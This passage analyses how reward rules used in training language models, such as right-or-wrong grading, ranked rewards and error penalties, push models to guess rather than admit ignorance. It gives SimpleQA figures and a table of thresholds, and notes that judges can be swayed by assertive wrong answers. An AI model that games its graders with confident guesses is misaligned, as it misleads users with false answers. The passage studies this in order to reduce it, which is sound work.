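OpenAI's summary of that research gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini model got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A score that counts only correct answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

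This incentive to guess would exist without ranking, even for a single answer scored alone, and subtracting the group's average does not remove it. Ranking can even discourage guessing if the judge puts a correct answer first, an admission of ignorance second and a wrong answer last. The table assumes that the other seven answers in a group of eight are all admissions of ignorance and that tied answers share the reward.

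| Reward rule | Chance of being right above which guessing pays |
|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise | 0% |
| Ranked, 1 for the best only | 12.5% |
| Ranked, evenly spaced rewards | 50% |
| 1 for correct, −3 for wrong, 0 for admitting ignorance | 75% |
| Ranked, −1 for the worst only | 87.5% |

The threshold in the second row follows because an eighth admission of ignorance would share first place and earn one eighth of the reward, while a correct guess would earn all of it. If the other seven answers are independent guesses instead, this threshold rises to about 26%, the one in the last row falls to about 74%, and the one for evenly spaced rewards stays at 50%. So even the rule that most favors gambling encourages less guessing than right-or-wrong grading.

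The fourth row is an example of Kalai and colleagues' proposed remedy, which is to state a confidence threshold and penalize errors accordingly. Developers can set this threshold according to the harm a wrong answer would do, whereas a ranking rule sets it indirectly through the spacing of the rewards.

All these thresholds assume that the judge can recognize a wrong answer. If it can't, it may rate a confident guess above an admission of ignorance, and guessing is then the better strategy however low the chance of being right. Changing the rank-to-reward rule would not correct this bias in the judge. Tripathi and colleagues found that assertive rewriting swayed judges more in direct comparisons, which suggests that comparison could make the problem worse.

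To test the reward rule directly, developers could train three models with the same judge and rankings but different rewards. The first would get evenly spaced rewards, the second a reward only for the best answer, and the third a penalty only for the worst. If the theory is right, the second model should guess most often and the third least. Developers would need to measure errors and admissions of ignorance separately, since models with the same share of correct answers can differ widely in how often they are wrong.
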